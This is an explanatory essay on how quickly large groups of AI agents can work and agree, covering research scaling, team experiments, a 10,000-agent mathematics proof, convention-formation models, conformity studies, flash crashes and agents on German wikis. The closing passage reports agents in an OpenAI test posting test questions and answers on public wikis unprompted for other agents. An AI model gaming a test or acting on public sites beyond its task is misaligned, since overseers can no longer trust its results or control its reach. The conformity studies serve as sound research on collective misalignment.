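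Steinhardt also estimates that a million copies could do 2,500 years of learning in a day by sharing what they learn. This figure is the sum of a million separate days of experience. Many copies would learn the same things that day, and none would learn anything that takes a month of practice.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply similar multiplication to scientific research. They estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls tenfold per year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. If developers used both gains to run more copies, the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold per year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% per year.

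They then subtract something for duplication. When more people work on a field at the same time, they more often do the same work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. The usual way to model this is to raise the number of researchers to a power below one:

rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^0.75

By this formula, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast, and a million times as many make progress about 32,000 times as fast. Adding researchers is therefore an inefficient but still powerful substitute for speeding them up. The model separately accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances.

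The exponent of 0.75 is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication arises because the most talented people become researchers first, so those who join later are less able on average. Identical copies would not have this problem, so their exponent could be closer to one. But copies of one model share the same training and may have the same ideas, which would increase duplication.

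How the formula behaves at very large numbers matters even more. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which researchers take up the most divisible problems first, so each further increase in their number helps less. Progress then grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The two versions agree about small increases from today's level but differ enormously about large ones:

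| Increase in researchers | Speed-up with exponent 0.75 | Speed-up with logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 32 | 4.5 |
| Million-fold | 32,000 | 11 |
| 10-billion-fold | 32 million | 18 |

The last row matches a calculation by Genewein and colleagues, who found that a decade of growth at current rates would increase effective compute 10-billion-fold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware. Neither speed-up in the table accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

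MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into one decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. Their conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase, which is far more than enough if the exponent is right. With the logarithm, the same increase would make progress only about 13 times as fast, and they concede that their case would no longer be clear.

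They also concede that research needs laboratories and equipment and has to wait for experiments. But they argue that overall progress is an average, so advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slower fields. They add that researchers with almost unlimited time to think would design much better experiments. The argument about averages is weaker when one field depends on another. If chemists design drugs a hundred times faster but clinical trials take as long as before, patients will not get new drugs a hundred times sooner.

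### Experiments with teams of agents

Controlled experiments on trading speed for numbers have so far used small teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total computation as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. This tested whether a fixed amount of computation is more useful as one long sequence or as several shorter ones.

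| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at the effects on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each action changed what the player could do next. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary. Teams whose members worked without communicating scored just 17% on these planning tasks.

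On average across all tasks and team structures, using a team made almost no difference. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already scored above about 45%, because there was less to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. Kim and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured the quality of the results rather than how fast the teams finished.

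*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports how long teams of one to five agents took to finish programming jobs with 20 subtasks each. The jobs differed in how many subtasks depended on others. Amdahl's law limits five agents to finishing the most divisible jobs 3.6 times as fast as one agent, the mixed jobs 1.7 times as fast and the most sequential jobs 1.2 times as fast.

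The results followed this order but mostly fell short of the limits. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speed-up across all runs was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team took longer than a single agent. These agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the necessary earlier work existed. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. However, agents that chose their own subtasks could take over unfinished ones, and they spent less time waiting for slow teammates.

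Teams also used more tokens. On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. Over all jobs, their token use typically rose about as much as their speed. At that rate, a team that worked 2.5 times as fast would cost 2.5 times as much, which is more than Claude's fast mode costs. Adding agents is therefore cheaper than using fast mode only when the agents can divide a job with little duplication.

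In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalog. The number of tokens per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, which Wu and colleagues treat as the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest. Tokens per agent can fall just because more agents share the total, and the measure doesn't show whether a team of eight worked faster or better.

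### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used more than 300 times as many agents as Wu and colleagues' largest team on a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started:

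10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 hours ≈ 100 agent-years

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 of them worked the whole time, each wrote 13 million tokens at about 41 per second, an ordinary speed for a language model and roughly five times the rate of human thought. At that speed, an 88-hour chain of thought equals about 54 working days of a person's thinking. Any work the agents had to do in sequence must have fit within that limit, and nearly all of the 100 agent-years came from working in parallel.

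Many copies are especially useful when searching for a promising idea. If each independent approach has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63% with 100 approaches and 99% with 500. Copies with the same instructions would probably try similar ideas, so OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches.

The agents communicated surprisingly little. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 per agent, so each agent sent one about every 20 minutes. Constant discussion among all 10,000 agents would have been unmanageable, because they form about 50 million possible pairs. OpenAI's researchers did some of the coordination by moving agents from other problems and using Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also replaced the model with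 a better-trained version during the run.

The 10,000 agents were not necessarily 10,000 times faster than one would have been. OpenAI did not report a run with one agent or a thousand on the same problem. A single agent might have avoided much of the duplicated work, or it might never have found the proof. The nearest comparison is a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, or about seven agent-months of work. But it was a different problem, and OpenAI then gave its solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

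Important steps also came before the 88 hours began. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Martínez-Zoroa began developing in a 2021 doctoral thesis.

Mathematics is a favorable case because agents can test ideas without waiting for a laboratory or a customer, and software can check a finished proof. Formally checking this proof took another 17 hours. In Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing for the run cost several million dollars.

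### Bottlenecks in software development

Most software has to pass through people before anyone can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Automatic code completion raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a project, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

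The increase was much smaller in finished products. Developers with all three kinds of tool started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports that developers with interactive tools wrote 741% more lines of code but published only 20% more releases.

Amdahl's law could roughly explain this. If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else took as long as before, a 1.3-fold increase in releases would mean that coding had taken about 36% of the time spent on each release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The study counted commits and releases rather than hours, so these percentages are only illustrative.

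Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean a release needs the two in fixed proportions, while a very high one would mean either could easily replace the other. At 0.25, more AI effort adds little unless people also do more reviewing, testing and deciding. Faster development also doesn't give people more time to use apps. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app stores but no increase in total usage.

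These results apply to software that people still review and release. They are weaker evidence about projects in which agents do every step and an automatic test decides whether the result is good enough.

### Evidence from AI research

AI research has its own bottlenecks, since researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) calculated what eight times as much code would mean for their total output. If they had spent half their time coding before AI and the new code was as useful as the old, a standard economic formula known as Cobb-Douglas gives

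8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1.78 times if coding becomes eight times faster and researchers keep the same mix of work. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, they still spend half their time coding, and the additional code partly makes up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might test many versions of an idea instead of thinking longer about which one to test. The result would be lower if much of the additional code were less useful, as the gap between lines of code and releases on GitHub suggests it can be.

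METR published a more direct estimate in November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the scores measure performance on "well specified tasks", so progress on vaguer work may have sped up by a different amount.

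Individual researchers reported much larger gains. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If a 12-fold speed-up applied to a little over half of the research process and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.9. The gap may also have other causes. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. It also describes the newest model, while the 1.9-fold estimate covers a year in which employees mostly used weaker ones. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported a gain about half as large.

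METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against a fixed limit close to the current pace. A company can also relieve one shortage after another, for example by giving experiments a larger share of its chips. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The estimate also does not separate the effect of faster work from the effect of more copies, so it cannot show how much Anthropic would gain by running ten times as many agents on the same research.

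## What sets the pace of change in a group of AI agents

Agents that work together have to settle many small questions with no single right answer, such as what to call a file or how to write a date. A convention is a shared answer that a group settles on though others would have served. The time that a group needs to reach one is the product of two factors:

elapsed time = rounds needed × time per round

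In one round, each member gets about one chance to take in what others are doing and respond. The time for a round has four parts:

time per round = reading + writing + network delay + waiting

A hypothetical team of programming agents needs ten rounds to agree on a design. In each round, an agent reads the latest messages in half a second, writes 200 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and waits a tenth of a second for the network and five minutes for tests. The ten rounds take about 51 minutes. Doubling the writing speed would save 20 seconds, while halving the number of rounds would save 25 minutes.

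Adding agents to a group can lengthen each round. If every agent must hear from all the others before continuing, each round lasts as long as the slowest reply. When one reply in a hundred takes a minute instead of five seconds, about 10% of rounds take a minute in a group of ten, and almost all do in a group of 1,000. Larger groups also produce more to read. If 1,000 agents write 200 tokens each and all of them read everything, each must read 200,000 tokens per round. If they reply one at a time, as people do in a meeting, a round of five-second replies lasts 83 minutes.

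### Two simple models of agreement

Group size can also change the number of rounds, depending on how members influence one another. Suppose each agent holds option A or B, and the group starts evenly split. In the voter model, a randomly chosen agent copies the option of another randomly chosen agent. A switch from A to B is as likely as one from B to A, so the number of agents that hold A moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall.

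A random walk of this kind takes about d² steps to cover a distance d. A group of N agents has to cover N/2 to become unanimous, so it needs a number of steps proportional to N². Since N steps make up one round, the number of rounds grows in proportion to N, a result that Baronchelli (2018) reviews in *The emergence of consensus*. For a large group that starts evenly split, the average is

rounds ≈ N × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 N

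Now suppose that each agent looks at the whole group when its turn comes and takes the more popular option. Once A is ahead, nobody leaves it, and the group only has to wait until every agent that holds B has had a turn. About 63% of the remaining minority gets a turn in each round, so the minority shrinks by a constant proportion and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of N:

rounds ≈ ln(N/2) + 0.58

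| Group size | Rounds with random copying | Rounds with strict majority-following |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 13.7 |

If a round takes two seconds at any group size, a million agents that copy others at random need 16 days to agree, while a million that follow the majority need 27 seconds, even though the agents in both groups think equally fast.

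Agents can follow the faster pattern without seeing the whole group. In the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form, a speaker says one of the names it knows to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer also knows the name, both drop all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. When an agent that knows only A meets one that knows both A and B, both end up with only A three times out of four. A name's lead therefore tends to widen, and with two names the number of rounds again grows with the logarithm of N.

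That result assumes that any agent can meet any other. If the agents sit on a grid and talk only to their neighbors, Baronchelli gives a time proportional to N. Different regions quickly settle on different names, and then the borders between them move slowly.

### Naming games with people and language models

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a naming game with people recruited online. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, the software paired players at random, and both proposed a name for the face without knowing the other's choice. A match earned each player 50 cents, and a mismatch cost each 25 cents. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know how many others were playing.

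When any of 24 players could meet any other, one name spread to more than 60% of them by round 12 and to all of them between rounds 20 and 22. A group of 96 took about as many rounds, although only one group of that size played. Groups in which each player had four fixed neighbors did better at first, with some reaching a 50% success rate by round 4. But they split into local factions and had not agreed on one name when the game ended.

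*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by groups of 24 language model agents. The agents chose from ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each prompt listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. Groups using three of the four models had a shared convention by round 15, while those using Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

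The agents reacted strongly to each result, which helps explain why they agreed so quickly. In a version with two names, Llama 3.1 repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a first-round match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

The two studies may count rounds differently, so the language models' small advantage, 15 rounds against 20 to 22 for people, may not be real. In the human game, each player met one partner per round. A follow-up to the language model study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), defines a round as N pairwise meetings among N agents, which gives each agent two meetings on average. If the earlier study used the same definition, its agents had about 30 meetings each, more than the people had.

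Any large advantage in elapsed time must therefore come from shorter rounds. If a person takes 20 seconds to think of a name, type it and see the result, 22 rounds last about seven minutes. If an agent takes three seconds per meeting and the pairs play simultaneously, 30 meetings last a minute and a half. With these assumed times, the agents reach agreement about five times as fast. They could be much faster if they replied with a single letter and no reasoning. If they reasoned for a minute before each choice, they would be slower than the people.

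### Majority-following in larger groups

In a different experiment, agents could see the whole group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of all the others and the option each supported, then asked it to choose between two meaningless labels. One agent updated its choice at a time, without remembering earlier turns. The researchers describe the state of the group by

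m = (agents for A − agents for B) ÷ N

which runs from −1 to 1. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose A followed the curve

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β · m) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that also runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. A random copier or an agent with β = 1 would join the larger side 60% of the time. An agent with β = 3.75, about the value that matches GPT-4 Turbo's results, would join it 82% of the time.

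Larger groups need a higher β to become unanimous. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). With β = 2, that is about 1.8%, which produces around one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. The smaller group will often have no dissenters for a moment, and the experiment then counts it as agreed. In the larger group, the chance of this at any given moment is less than one in ten million. The expected number of dissenters falls below one when

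β > ½ ln N

or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above this threshold, the time to agree grows with the logarithm of group size, but below it the time grows exponentially.

The agents' β also tended to fall as the list of opinions got longer, so most models had a critical size beyond which they could not, in practice, reach unanimity. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The timing for GPT-4 Turbo at that size comes from a single run. All these models are now old, and since critical size rose steeply with a model's general ability, newer models may reach unanimity in larger groups.

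A group of 1,000 agents with β = 2 would soon reach about 98% agreement and stay there without becoming unanimous. That is enough for many conventions, but not for a file format that every program must be able to read.

The comparison with people is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. For people, the paper uses Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain relationships with about 150 to 200 others. That number describes friendships and informal groups, and no people played the game with the list of opinions. In the naming game, 96 strangers agreed without knowing that there was a group. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the version published in 2026, also makes the comparison with Dunbar's number.

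Flint and colleagues studied how group size affects naming games among agents that see only their own recent meetings. Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive, so they measured each model's response probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings and used them to simulate groups. The typical time to agreement grew with the logarithm of group size and then leveled off. An agent's prompt is the same length in a group of ten as in a group of 10,000, which may be why increasing group size delayed agreement so little.

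Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between two words, they settled on the same one in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A few early coincidences can decide the result in a small group, but in a large one they average out and the model's tendencies determine the result. However, with two of the eleven word pairs, large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree at all.

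Groups of agents agree less reliably on more demanding tasks. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number. Every agent could message every other, and none had a reason to prefer any particular value, but the groups often failed, and larger ones failed more often. The groups that failed usually ran out of time or stopped making progress, so the number of rounds in a successful naming game is a poor guide to how long a real negotiation will take.

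Agents also follow a majority less readily when they can tell that it is wrong. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which all eleven models conformed to their peers to some degree, but larger models were more independent. This need not contradict the finding that more capable models have a higher β, because the eleven models faced questions with correct answers, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no reason to choose either label except its popularity. Conformity also grows with the number of peers who agree and with a model's uncertainty, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that it depends on which group the peers appear to belong to.

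### Why a quick agreement can be slow to change

Conformity helps a group agree quickly, but it can also keep the group from changing later. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, a group that had settled on a name normally kept it indefinitely. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name and recorded how many it took to convert the rest, within 30 rounds for most models. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name was already established. One earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25%.

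De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the majority experiment with options that mean something, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They extended the formula with a term h for the model's own preference:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β · (m + h)] + 1}

With β = 2 and a mild preference for A (h = 0.1), an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time. If everyone else supports B, it chooses A less than 3% of the time. The group therefore stays with B even though each agent leans toward A, because each agent keeps seeing the others support B.

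In simulations of 50 agents running Google's model Gemma 3, groups that started evenly split on how to classify gender always came to favor self-identification over biological sex. When 90% of the agents started out favoring biological sex, nearly all groups kept that view. The researchers also added 35 agents that never changed their position, then later removed them. The group kept the view that the added agents had pushed, although no agent remembered them. The preference for renewable energy was much stronger. Even after 225 stubborn agents had pushed against it, the group returned to its original view once they were removed.

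Gemma could be trapped in this way on more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions, and ChatGPT on about 30%. The agents saw only a list of positions, so the experiments don't show whether arguments or evidence would have freed them.

### Delays between distant machines

Distance hardly affects the pace of present groups of agents, although messages take time to travel however fast the agents think. Light covers about 200,000 kilometers per second in an optical fiber, so a message between machines 10,000 kilometers apart, roughly the distance from Frankfurt to Singapore, takes at least 50 milliseconds each way. A model that writes 70 tokens per second would write seven tokens during the 100-millisecond round trip.

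It would matter a great deal to a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a person:

0.1 s × 10,000 = 1,000 s ≈ 17 minutes

A conversation with 20 replies would take two seconds by an ordinary clock, but each participant would feel that it had waited more than five and a half hours. Such minds would have good reason to send long messages and do other work between replies, as people did when they wrote letters.

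The delay also limits how much faster the group becomes. If people need 20 seconds per round, minds that think 10,000 times faster need two milliseconds. If messages also take 100 milliseconds to travel, each round takes 102 milliseconds, so the group is only about 200 times faster than the people. Light in a fiber makes the round trip between machines 100 meters apart in one building in a millionth of a second. If their equipment added no delay, these machines could exchange 100,000 messages in the time one exchange with the other continent takes. Fast minds in different data centers might then develop different conventions, much as the players with only four neighbors did.

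### Could machine culture evolve faster than human culture?

Cultural evolution is the process by which new words, tools and methods arise, spread and survive or disappear. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that this process would eventually run much faster among superintelligent AI systems than among people. A person has to compress what they know into speech or writing, and the learner has to reconstruct it. Operators can copy AI instances along with their memory, and the instances can share complete records of their experience. Instances with the same weights could also pool the changes they make to those weights while learning.

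These advantages mostly affect how things spread. A culture also needs new variants and a way to select the good ones, and the slowest of these three steps limits how fast it improves.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting in each round. Exact copying prevents knowledge from getting lost, but it also preserves mistakes and creates nothing new. People can sometimes adopt a new convention all at once, too. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one morning in 1967, although the preparations took years. But an operator can make such changes to machines routinely and at little cost.

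High bandwidth is less useful when there are many senders. If a million agents each record 1,000 tokens of lessons, they produce a billion tokens a day. An agent that can hold a million tokens at once has room for a thousandth of that, so something has to select and summarize the lessons. This reintroduces the lossy compression that slows people down. Genewein and colleagues also note that seeing a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones. They cite Neil Lawrence's argument that the low bandwidth of human communication is partly an advantage, because it forces people to form abstract models of the world.

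Lack of variety may be the most serious problem, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Flint and colleagues' large groups reached the same result in nearly every run. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far copies with different instructions can provide the benefits that human groups get from different specialists. A culture of near-identical agents might agree very quickly and then have few different ideas left to select from.

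One good reply to this objection is that people converge too. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which separate large groups invented similar systems of categories, although their members differed considerably as individuals. Another is that AI systems have produced real novelty. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol was unlike anything in human play.

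Agents that start out similar can also become different. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute. The agents gradually specialized, and in several tasks a group of weaker agents did better than a stronger system working alone. The market provided both variety and selection. These results show how well the groups performed, but not how fast a culture of such agents would change.

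AlphaGo and the market both had a clear measure of success. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can score millions of games without human judgment. Many other ideas are slow to test, or the results are disputed. Genewein and colleagues warn that repeated self-improvement may stall or go wrong unless methods for evaluating the results improve just as quickly. Machine culture therefore has the best chance of outpacing human culture in areas such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check most of the work.

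### Shared text and new models

Running a model does not change its weights, but agents can still build on earlier work by writing notes, tools and proofs that others read. In June 2026, for example, agents that remembered nothing after about an hour left information for their successors on a public wiki (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, 2026).

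Change through shared text can be very fast. If a million agents work on half-hour tasks and read the same file of instructions before each one, a new note in that file reaches all of them within half an hour. But every agent has to reread the note before each task, so a note of 1,000 tokens adds a billion tokens of reading every half hour, and it takes up space that other notes could use. Agents can easily learn from a note that a certain database is out of date, but a note is much less likely to give them a skill that takes long practice.

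Changes to a model's weights are slower but last longer. A small amount of additional training may take hours, while a new leading model takes months. Once developers have trained a lesson into the weights, every copy of the model has it without having to read it. Genewein and colleagues describe how the proofs, programs and solutions that one generation of models produces can become training material for the next.

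If agents update their shared notes once an hour and their developer replaces the model every nine months, the notes go through about 6,600 revisions for each change of model. Most of those revisions may be trivial, and the same model's abilities limit all of them. The next model can read the old notes immediately but may respond to them differently. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, groups of Microsoft's Phi-4 agents choosing between "her" and "his" settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "his", although the two models showed nearly identical preferences when tested alone.

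## Recorded cases of fast collective behaviour among machines

Naming games and majority experiments show how quickly agents can agree in settings designed by researchers. Outside the laboratory, the longest record comes from financial markets, where programs have traded with one another in fractions of a second for about two decades. The best records of large groups of language model agents date from 2026.

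### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, contracts and funds that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares, published the official explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centers on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the index.

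*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's sales target for each minute was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next was 9,000, even if most of the buyers were other programs that resold within seconds. Heavy trading among programs could therefore speed up the selling without bringing in buyers who would hold the contracts.

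High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, traded heavily among themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. They and the slower traders who also act as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000.

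Meanwhile, other buyers were withdrawing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman 2010), an account by an SEC official, reports that standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and only about 1,000 some four minutes later. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilized, and the contract gained more than 40 points in three minutes. No person could have recognized the final drop and stopped trading in half a second, but people had chosen the pause's trigger in advance.

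Human hesitation made the next stage worse. Many firms stopped trading individual shares because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Their own automatic pauses also began at different times. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

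The number of machines involved is uncertain. In an earlier version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) classified over 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day, but many belonged to people or small investors. In the stock market, 17 high-frequency traders accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, but this too is a count of traders rather than programs.

Regulators published a preliminary report 12 days after the crash, but it offered no real explanation. They needed until mid-August to assemble the stock market data. The full report came out after 147 days, and the dispute continued. The data company Nanex argued that none of the orders from the fund's program were for immediate execution, while a later study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half were. The fund sold about half of its contracts after the E-mini had begun to recover, so the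 order's size alone cannot explain the crash.

High-frequency traders' role is also easy to overstate. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' holdings had the same relation to prices during the crash as on the three previous days. Berman concluded that the traders had sold along with everyone else as prices fell, but had not directly caused the wave of share selling.

### Price jumps shorter than a second

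Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argue that trading programs produce a distinct kind of collective behaviour when people are too slow to take part. Their 2012 version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, describes 18,520 sudden price changes in US shares between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds.

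Johnson and colleagues compare these times with human limits. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. Price changes that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which larger events are steadily rarer. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter changes, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. They interpret these durations as the range in which people lose their influence on prices.

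Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each program chooses its next trade by looking at the last *m* price movements. If there are N programs, the ratio of different strategies to programs is

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

With 1,000 programs and a memory of 12 movements, there are 8,192 strategies, so few programs share one, and the model's typical price fluctuation is about 30 units. With a memory of only three movements, there are 16 strategies, and about 62 programs share each. Many of them then buy or sell at the same moment, and the typical fluctuation rises to between 144 and 204 units. The large price changes in the model come directly from many programs doing the same thing. High speed contributes indirectly, because very fast programs have to be simple, and simple programs tend to share strategies.

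*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) proposes an explanation that doesn't require many traders to act together. US rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the next-best offers behind it. With an intermarket sweep order, a trader can take the best offers everywhere and then keep trading through the remaining offers on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better ones. The price on that exchange can then collapse while plenty of buyers remain elsewhere.

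Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 sudden price changes from four volatile months. On average, they lasted 413 milliseconds and involved 19 trades. Sweep orders started 68% of them, and the automatic forwarding of orders between exchanges started another 5%. The remaining 28% fit neither definition. In one case, in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds through 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweeps.

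A single program could have caused that drop. If many of the other events were similar, Johnson and colleagues recorded far less collective behavior than the number of events suggests. They had argued against a regulatory cause because rises and falls were about equally common, but traders can use sweep orders to buy as well as sell. Neither study could identify the traders, so the data do not show how often several programs were involved. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found that liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers, is the dominant factor in such events. This fits the sweep-order explanation well, though many programs trading at once could also exhaust the supply.

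These sub-second events had been happening for more than four years before the public learned about them in late 2010, when Nanex studied market data after the May crash. The gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged 0.24% in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after, so the effects lasted long enough for people to observe.

### Agents on a German wiki

Between May 24 and June 22, 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis, websites that visitors can edit. De Marzo and colleagues describe a series of timed questions that required agents to find figures on public statistics sites. Each agent answered five or six versions of a question, typically 10 to 90 minutes apart. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate, agents that were further along recorded their questions and answers on the wikis so that others on the same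 task could prepare.

The record contains 3,099 usernames, excluding known human accounts. De Marzo and colleagues focused on the 1,201 that had edited at least one page about a test task. Most of the others belonged to agents that were posting links and had no test to pass. Usernames don't match agents exactly, because an agent could change its name and several agents could share one.

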